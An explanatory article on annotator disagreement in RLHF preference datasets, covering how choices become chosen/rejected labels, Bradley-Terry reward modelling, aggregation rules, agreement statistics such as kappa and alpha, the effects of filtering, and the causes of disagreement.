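# Annotator disagreement in human preference datasets and how it is aggregated

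## How does an annotator's choice become a training target?

Developers train chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, after which it can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Developers then tune it, partly using judgments from annotators. Annotators are people whom developers pay or recruit to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate responses and annotators' choices.

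Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, even when they have the same instructions, but the developer still has to produce one model. Aggregation is any rule that turns several judgments into one label, score or decision. Some developers choose this rule deliberately, while others use the one already built into their training procedure by default.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari games. Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the canonical recipe for language models.

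AI feedback and verifiable rewards are now alternatives to human judgments. With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses instead of a human annotator doing so. With verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem or coding task is right, without using anyone's preferences. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and an AI judgment less than a cent.

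Developers still use human preference data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists it beside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". According to the same document, the tuning is meant to produce behaviour that fits Claude's constitution, a written statement of the values the model should have. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but the entry does not separate human from AI judgments.

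These two developers still routinely use human preference data, which matters most where no program can check the answer. It is no longer the only source of training signal, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### On the annotator's screen

We can use one of Lambert's examples to follow a judgment through the whole procedure. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Response A bluntly tells them to practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. Response B is warmer. It calls the panic normal and suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember.

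An annotator sees two responses and the developer's instructions, which can be long and cover many priorities and corner cases. In a forced choice, the annotator must pick A or B. A graded preference also records how strong the preference is. A five-point scale, for example, runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the annotator has to lean one way. In the other common format, the annotator scores each response separately from 1 to 5, and the developer forms pairs from the scores afterwards. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments, the highest-scored response to a prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-scored one.

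These formats collect different amounts of information, but most of the difference disappears at the next step. Here is what an annotator with a mild preference for B might enter in each one.

| Format | The annotator's entry | What the developer usually keeps for training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | B | B chosen, A rejected |
| Five-point preference | 4, "B better" | B chosen, A rejected |
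| Score from 1 to 5 for each response | A: 3, B: 4 | B chosen, A rejected |

Lambert describes reducing each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response as the most common practice. This format records a strong preference and a slight one identically, and it cannot record a tie. When Meta trained Llama 2, it did keep the strength of preference, by requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores where annotators had expressed a stronger preference. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

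The label "chosen" means only that the annotator judged a response better than the alternative on the screen, and both responses can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels like the answers in a mathematical dataset, since people make these judgments under particular instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident tone even when the content is false.

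### From label to score

Annotators cannot judge every response a model will produce, so developers usually use their judgments to train a reward model, which can score any response to a prompt. Developers typically start with a language model that can already follow instructions and add a small layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

The annotators never supplied such numbers. They only made comparisons, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their two scores. In its older form each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of both. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the version used for language models:

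P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap affects the result, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0.

Training then looks for scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

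loss = -log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected)))

Suppose the reward model scores the warm response 1 point above the blunt one. If the annotator chose the warm response, the loss is 0.31 (with natural logarithms), and a training step widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the blunt response, the loss is 1.31, and the step narrows it by a larger amount. Training repeats this over the whole dataset, usually in a single pass, because further passes tend to make the reward model fit its examples too closely.

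*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Developers use the Bradley-Terry model because it gives a simple loss, and the textbook cautions that using it does not imply that human values are a single number. The scores become less trustworthy for responses unlike those in the dataset.

### From score to tuned model

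In the last stage, the language model writes several responses to each of a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also limit how much this training can change the language model, because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, and with enough optimization the language model will produce responses that score well but that people find poor.

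After tuning, the model may answer the panicking speaker in the style of response B. It may also answer a nervous exam candidate that way, although no annotator saw an exam prompt. This generalization is why RLHF is useful, and also why a disagreement over one pair can affect the model's answers to other prompts.

Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It needs the same labels, so developers still have to deal with annotators who disagree.

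### Where several judgments become one

Suppose ten annotators judge the presentation pair, and seven prefer the warm response while three prefer the blunt one. Developers can combine these judgments before training, in the loss function, or when the tuned model answers.

Merging judgments before training is the most visible form of aggregation. Coyne's outline of the pipeline in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes it a separate step between the annotators' judgments and the reward model. A majority vote turns the ten judgments into one label, "B chosen", and drops the three votes for A, the blunt response, from the dataset. The developer could instead keep a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each option, here 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), current practice is to train on the majority label and to filter out or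 give less weight to the items with the most disagreement.

A developer can also skip the vote and put all ten judgments into the training data as separate records. Training still merges them, because the reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the annotator's identity, and so must fit everyone's comparisons with one score per response. For this pair alone, the loss is smallest when the warm response scores about 0.85 higher, the gap at which the formula gives 70%. The resulting ranking is harder to predict over many pairs, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that under idealised conditions it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by its average share of wins against the other options.

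Even a perfect record of the 70/30 split doesn't settle which single reply a panicking user gets. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whichever reply scores higher on average, so with enough tuning it could give the warm reply almost every time, even though three in ten annotators preferred the other. A developer who wants a different result has to design for it, for instance by having the model adapt to the user or ask what kind of help they want.

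All of this assumes ten judgments per pair, but many preference datasets have only one. Coyne's merging step therefore applies only if more than one annotator judged the item. Cost is an obvious reason to stop at one. At a dollar per judgment, 100,000 pairs cost $100,000 with one annotator per pair and $500,000 with five.

In the presentation example, if one of the ten annotators were picked at random to label the pair, the dataset would record "B chosen" seven times in ten and "A chosen" three times in ten. Either record looks the same as one from a pair on which all ten agree, so nobody can recover the disagreement from that entry. At most, it shows up indirectly as opposite labels on similar pairs, and an analyst cannot easily tell whether those reflect a difference of opinion or a careless click.

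### Whose judgment sets the standard

When annotators split, collecting more votes does not settle whose vote the developer was trying to learn. For example, someone with high blood pressure might ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. One response explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that treat it, then goes through the circumstances that make this worse. The other, in three sentences, tells the person to hold off and ask a pharmacist which painkiller suits them.

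Annotators can follow the same instructions and still choose between two responses for different reasons. A doctor might choose the longer one because it is complete, while a patient might choose the shorter one because they can act on it right away. A crowdworker with no medical training and a minute to spend might also choose the longer one, but only because it looks thorough. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else.

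The reference evaluator is the person or group whose judgment defines a good output, and it may not be the annotator. A hospital building a tool for its clinicians may choose doctors as the reference evaluator and hire crowdworkers to approximate their judgment. A crowdworker who disagrees with what doctors would say has then made a mistake. If a company with a consumer app chooses patients instead, a doctor's vote for a long response would be mistaken when patients would prefer a shorter one. The two developers could therefore be right to derive different labels from identical votes. It is disputed whether annotators really act as stand-ins for the developer, as sources of evidence, or as people with a say of their own.

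Developers can also settle on a reference evaluator without noticing. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that collects customer feedback to train a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college. Nobody at the company decided that wealthier customers should define a good answer, and the reward model had no data on income, so it could not learn that the two groups wanted different things.

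## How often do annotators agree?

When several annotators judge the same pair, they often choose different responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found such splits on 39% of pairs in one preference dataset and 24% in another, after excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement score of 0.89 for a newer dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the difference between these results comes from how researchers calculate agreement and which judgments they remove first.

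### Correcting for chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same judgment on the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. For a larger group, analysts can average this share over every pair of annotators.

Some matches happen by luck. Two people who flipped coins instead of reading the responses would still agree on about half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The standard formula, as in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), is

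kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the expected agreement, which depends on how often each annotator picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs, their kappa still depends on how often they pick the response on the left of the screen.

| | Each picks the left response 50% of the time | Each picks the left response 80% of the time |
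|---|---|---|
| Both choose left | 35 pairs | 65 pairs |
| Both choose right | 35 pairs | 5 pairs |
| They disagree | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
| Kappa | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.06 |

The kappa of 0.06 is low because knowing one annotator's choice barely helps to predict the other's. Of the 20 pairs where the first annotator chose the right-hand response, the second also chose it for only 5, or 25%. That is close to the 20% of all pairs where the second annotator chose the right-hand response.

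If a developer always put the stronger model's response on the same side, annotators could choose that side 80% of the time. Shuffling the order brings each side's share closer to half. When the two shares are exactly equal, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, 73% to 0.46 and 80% to 0.60. This conversion only works when annotators choose between two options without ties.

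### Graded answers and larger groups

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally. On a five-point preference scale, one annotator might enter "B better" and another "B much better", and plain kappa would treat this like a clash between "A much better" and "B much better". Quadratic weighted kappa instead gives each mismatch a cost, which is the square of the number of steps between the two answers. Neighbouring answers cost 1 and opposite ends of the scale cost 16. Then

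weighted kappa = 1 - (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements based only on the distance between ratings, which can be misleading for preferences. "A better" and "B better" are two steps apart, as are a tie and "B much better", so both pairs get a penalty of 4, although the annotators picked opposite responses only in the first pair. Weighted kappa therefore doesn't show how often annotators chose the same response.

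Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, as the definition in *MentalMARBERT* (2026) makes clear:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators and for different kinds of scale, and it can handle items that some annotators skipped. Cohen's kappa was designed for two annotators. If everyone judges every item, the choice of coefficient may hardly matter. In *SPOT* (2025), three annotators labelled the same 500 French online comments. Alpha was 0.8037, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups, was 0.8036.

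About 1,000 people annotated HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, but it was rare for several of them to rate the same set of items. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for using weighted Cohen's kappa instead of alpha or Fleiss' kappa.

Alpha can also be much lower than percent agreement. In *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a dataset about relationships between people, annotators had an exact match rate of 86% on one of six dimensions, one of the highest rates in the dataset. Alpha for that dimension was only 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the whole dataset.

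### Figures from preference datasets

The older agreement figures are mostly percentages. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Most comparisons went to one person, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers calculate agreement. Annotators agreed 72% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had chosen these contractors with a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful outputs. A second group, hired without the test, agreed more often, at 77.3%.

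Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 examples that the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. This looks lower than other figures, but it does not measure how often two crowdworkers would have agreed with each other.

The splits at the start of this section come from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs. They chose the better response or a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of 1 between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. They used all the judgments on 12,000 pairs, including some that HelpSteer2's first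 release had left out.

A pair has diverging preferences when annotators prefer different responses and at least one preference is more than slight. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was also lower in MultiPref (0.268, compared with 0.389 in HelpSteer2), so its annotators appear more divided. But pairs with a significant preference on each side were less common in MultiPref (11%) than in HelpSteer2 (15%).

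The share of diverging pairs also depends on how many people judge each pair. If 80% of all potential annotators would prefer response B to response A, two annotators picked at random would split 32% of the time, three would split 48%, and four would split 59%. HelpSteer2's developers started with three annotators and added two more only when the first three differed widely, so the average was 3.41 annotators, compared with four for MultiPref.

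Two newer datasets use larger and more international groups of annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected HelpSteer3-Preference from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, some of them specialists in science, coding or particular languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and Meta published their individual choices, so other researchers can see how opinions vary on a single prompt.

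The table also includes HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of direct comparisons that annotators made alongside their HelpSteer2 scores.

| Dataset | Judgment format | Annotators per pair, and who they were | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization data (2020) | Nine-point scale between two summaries | Usually one; freelancers and staff of labelling services | 72% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ranking of four to nine responses | About 40 screened contractors in total | 72.6% |
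| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data (2022) | Choice between two, with strength | One; mostly US crowdworkers | About 63%, with researchers |
| MultiPref | Choice between two or a tie, with strength | Four different people | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% diverging |
| HelpSteer2, all judgments | Separate scores from 1 to 5 | Three to five; about 1,000 people in the US | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% diverging |
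| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Six grades of preference, no tie | Usually three to five; same project as HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Six grades of preference, no tie | Three to five; over 6,400 people, including specialists | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Choice among four | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts; people in five countries | Individual choices published |

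### Why the figures are hard to compare

Percent agreement and weighted kappa are different quantities, and even two agreement percentages can have different chance levels. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time with two responses, but a quarter of the time with the four in Community Alignment.

Agreement also depends on the responses being compared. OpenAI's agreement figures for summaries ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) attributes much of this variation to how much the two summaries differ in quality. In one of its examples from OpenAI's data, 22 annotators split 11 to 11, and in another, all 22 chose the same summary. A developer could therefore report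 higher agreement by giving annotators pairs that differ more in quality.

Annotators also can't disagree about options they aren't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but this difference won't appear in the data if every response is secular. When the researchers sampled four responses to everyday prompts in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Meta used this method for Community Alignment, which gives its annotators more opportunity to disagree.

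Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on which response was more helpful and 67% on which was safer. When asked instead for one overall preference, which required each of them to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, they agreed 62% of the time.

### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer2-Preference shows most clearly how filtering changes a reported figure. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, calculated weighted kappa at three points on the same data:

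1. With the raw preferences, kappa was 0.489.
2. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments on each pair and removed the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843.
3. They then removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, such as two slight votes for one response and one slight vote for the other. Kappa reached 0.878.

Suppose five annotators compare two responses, and three prefer B while two prefer A. Only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree. Keeping the three most similar judgments leaves three votes for B and discards both votes for A. With five annotators and only two options, at least three votes always match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if everyone flipped a coin. The effect is weaker with graded answers or fewer annotators, but the rule still selects for agreement.

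HelpSteer2's developers used a similar procedure on their helpfulness scores. They also clarified the instructions, reviewed the judgments and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped the responses whose scores were still widely spread, about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, they and their vendor excluded roughly half of the judgments. Clearer instructions may account for some of the increase, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of removing dissenting judgments.

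The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference also comes after filtering. Its developers attribute this figure to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers, but do not report agreement for the raw judgments. We therefore cannot tell whether its annotators agreed more than those whose raw judgments gave 0.489.

Developers can also screen the annotators themselves. For its summarization data, OpenAI kept annotators who met a minimum threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers, so agreement among those who remained partly reflects this selection. *HREF* (2024) describes a milder screen, in which annotators had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Such a test can catch careless annotators while leaving more room for differences of taste. Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers for agreement, but it dropped comparisons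 with the weakest available preference, which removed many close comparisons from the dataset.

A final check on filtered labels needs judgments that were not used to make them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3 and found that the combined labels agreed 100% of the time with the judgments used to make them, whenever the label was not a tie. The main audit instead held back one annotator's judgment and tested whether the other annotators' judgments could predict it.

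Filtering also raises agreement in other fields. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier project whose kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. After the project's researchers kept only sentences with a majority label and settled the remaining disagreements by consensus, kappas ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

### Does a kappa below 0.6 mean bad data?

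Researchers commonly treat data with a kappa below about 0.6 as unreliable. This threshold comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called agreement above 0.61 "substantial" and agreement above 0.81 "almost perfect". Krippendorff's 2004 standard is stricter and requires an alpha of at least 0.8 for strong reliability. *SPOT* cites both scales to support its labels.

Treating a low kappa as a sign of bad data assumes that each item has a right answer that competent annotators would find. This assumption is reasonable when they check whether a sentence contains a date, but much less so when they choose between a warm reply and a blunt one, because careful annotators can prefer different replies.

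Kappa also depends on which pairs the annotators see, so the 0.6 cutoff doesn't test the annotators alone. For an evenly balanced choice between two options, a kappa of 0.6 requires 80% agreement. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of a set of summary comparisons, a kappa of about 0.46, so their labels would count as bad data even though they wrote the instructions. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, so they would fail or pass depending on which summaries they compared.

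Gooding and Mansoor tested more directly whether data with low agreement produces a worse reward model. They built four training sets of 2,000 summary comparisons each from OpenAI's data. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate on new comparisons. But the most accurate model came from the balanced set, not the highest-agreement set. The researchers argue that easy comparisons teach a reward model only superficial differences, so it also needs difficult ones.

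When OpenAI tried to clean up its summarization data, it found that low-confidence judgments were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still gave a more accurate reward model than leaving them out. Removing annotators with lower agreement did not help either.

HelpSteer2 places more weight on agreement, which its early experiments suggested was crucial for training. A reward model trained on the filtered dataset scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and number of annotators per pair, so we cannot credit the gain to agreement alone. Gooding and Mansoor's experiment isolates agreement better, but it covers only one task and small training sets, and it did not test a cut-off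 of 0.6.

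## Why do annotators disagree, and how much of it is error?

Two annotators who choose different responses may want different things from a chatbot, or one of them may have misread a response. The dataset looks the same in both cases. According to *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), careful annotators can differ because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people hold opposing views, or more than one answer is correct.

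Length, style and unclear prompts contribute to many disagreements in preference datasets. But annotators also sometimes change their answers when they see the same pair again, so some disagreement would remain even if everybody wanted the same thing. It is hard to tell how much because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, widely used preference datasets rarely include two judgments of the same output by the same person.

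### What the responses differ in

Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of diverging preferences, grouped into four classes, from 100 randomly sampled diverging pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes.

| Class | Cause | Example of a pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
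|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 words on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
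| Response style | Complexity | A more and a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Rejecting physical punishment of a pet, or listing acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining to solve a garbled sum, or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Helping with a game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
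| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | Offering a method for finding prime numbers in answer to a different mathematical question | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because annotators can disagree about one pair for several reasons. For example, a pair with a long response with headings and a short, plain one can count under both verbosity and format.

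Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

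The "errors" row refers to errors in the responses, so we cannot read 14% and 24% as the shares of wrong votes. One annotator may miss a false claim while another notices it and considers it minor, and only the first has made a mistake. The text of the responses also doesn't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace pair, the researchers could still have attributed the split to verbosity. The shares cover only diverging pairs, and responses can differ just as much in length when annotators agree.

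The three researchers did not always assign the same causes either. Their kappa, which counted a match only when two researchers chose exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. With only 50 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the higher share of errors in HelpSteer2 could be due to chance. The gap in refusals probably reflects the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

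Agreement also varies with the subject, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Experts can check more of a legal or scientific report against facts, which could reduce differences of opinion but could also make mistakes easier to notice.

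### Who the annotators are

People's backgrounds may also affect their judgments. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, so differences between annotators could not come from having seen different prompts. The researchers also recorded ten demographic characteristics and 21 psychological measures, including education, politics, empathy and moral values.

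Annotators who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often tended to give higher harm ratings. Those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. But the traits tested accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing for combinations of traits, such as political affiliation together with experience of toxicity, raised this to 6.9%. In a separate analysis, features of the prompts accounted for 27.3%.

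If dividing people into two equal groups explained 2.3% of the variation in a bell-shaped set of ratings, a random person from the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Knowing someone's group would help very little in predicting their rating.

Li and colleagues caution that most of the variation in their data lies between prompts, which limits how much annotators' traits could explain. Because the 2.3% is a share of all the variation, traits may account for a larger share of the disagreement between people.

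Two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree on particular prompts. In the study, race and sexual orientation did not predict how harmful people found the prompts overall, but both affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. These effects were small, and the study covered only 100 people, who judged mostly borderline prompts. They rated prompts rather than choosing between responses, so annotators' backgrounds might matter more or less in a preference dataset.

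### When one person gives two answers

So far we have assumed that each annotator has one settled opinion about each item. We can check how far that is true by measuring test-retest consistency, which is how often an annotator repeats a judgment when shown the same item again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people choose between the same two responses. Participants judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a model had written one response with access to notes about the user and the other without them. Ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones.

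The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so the inconsistency did not come from having to guess what another user wanted. But with only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. All 75 comparisons began with a preference, and participants could also answer "about the same", so anyone who moved to a tie counted as inconsistent without having switched to the other response.

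Small changes may be more common than complete reversals. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. But on a preference scale without a midpoint, moving one step from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" reverses the training label.

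Ghafouri and colleagues use research on surveys and decision-making to explain why people change their answers. One explanation is that some answers are non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggests that many people had no stable view. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

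In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people construct preferences while answering a question, using whatever considerations come to mind. The wording of the question can affect the result. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. They may also choose option A over B in a direct comparison but then give B a higher score, which matters because preference datasets use both formats.

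Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference may contain some information about what someone wants. An annotator who would choose the warm reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. They are more concerned about answers that change with features the model should not learn from, such as the order of the responses.

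### How often are scores inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' responses on a 100-point scale. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. The similarity threshold was 0.9 out of 1 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

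These percentages are not error rates. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In more than half of the pairs, the annotator had scored two different responses and may have liked one better. The result also depends on the choice of pairs. In a robustness check in the same paper, which applies the same 0.9 threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this check includes so many more pairs.

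The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is meant to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The researchers later treat these ratings as expected, but their first analysis appears to include them among its 240 inconsistent cases.

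The other three pairs provide better evidence. One researcher judged that each pair made the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. That difference is hard to explain as a considered opinion, but it could come from a misreading or the change in wording.

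Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM where the same annotator gave different scores to identical responses from the same model. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Four looked like failures of the rating process, such as a middling score for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last looked like a real but unsettled opinion. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classified the Kanye West answer as a constructed preference because someone might see it as balanced one day and evasive another.

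The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we cannot conclude that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes, or even estimate how often people repeat their scores. They also inferred people's states of mind from the content, and acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. Some of the variation may come from how people use a 100-point scale. A person whose scores drift could still choose the same response each time in a direct comparison.

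### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by comparing how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how widely random sets of that person's ratings varied. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the remaining judgments stricter.

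An annotator's ratings can vary widely within a theme without being inconsistent. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful annotator might rate one privacy prompt at 10 and another at 90. Measuring consistency by that variation would make this person look less consistent than someone who gave every privacy prompt about the same rating.

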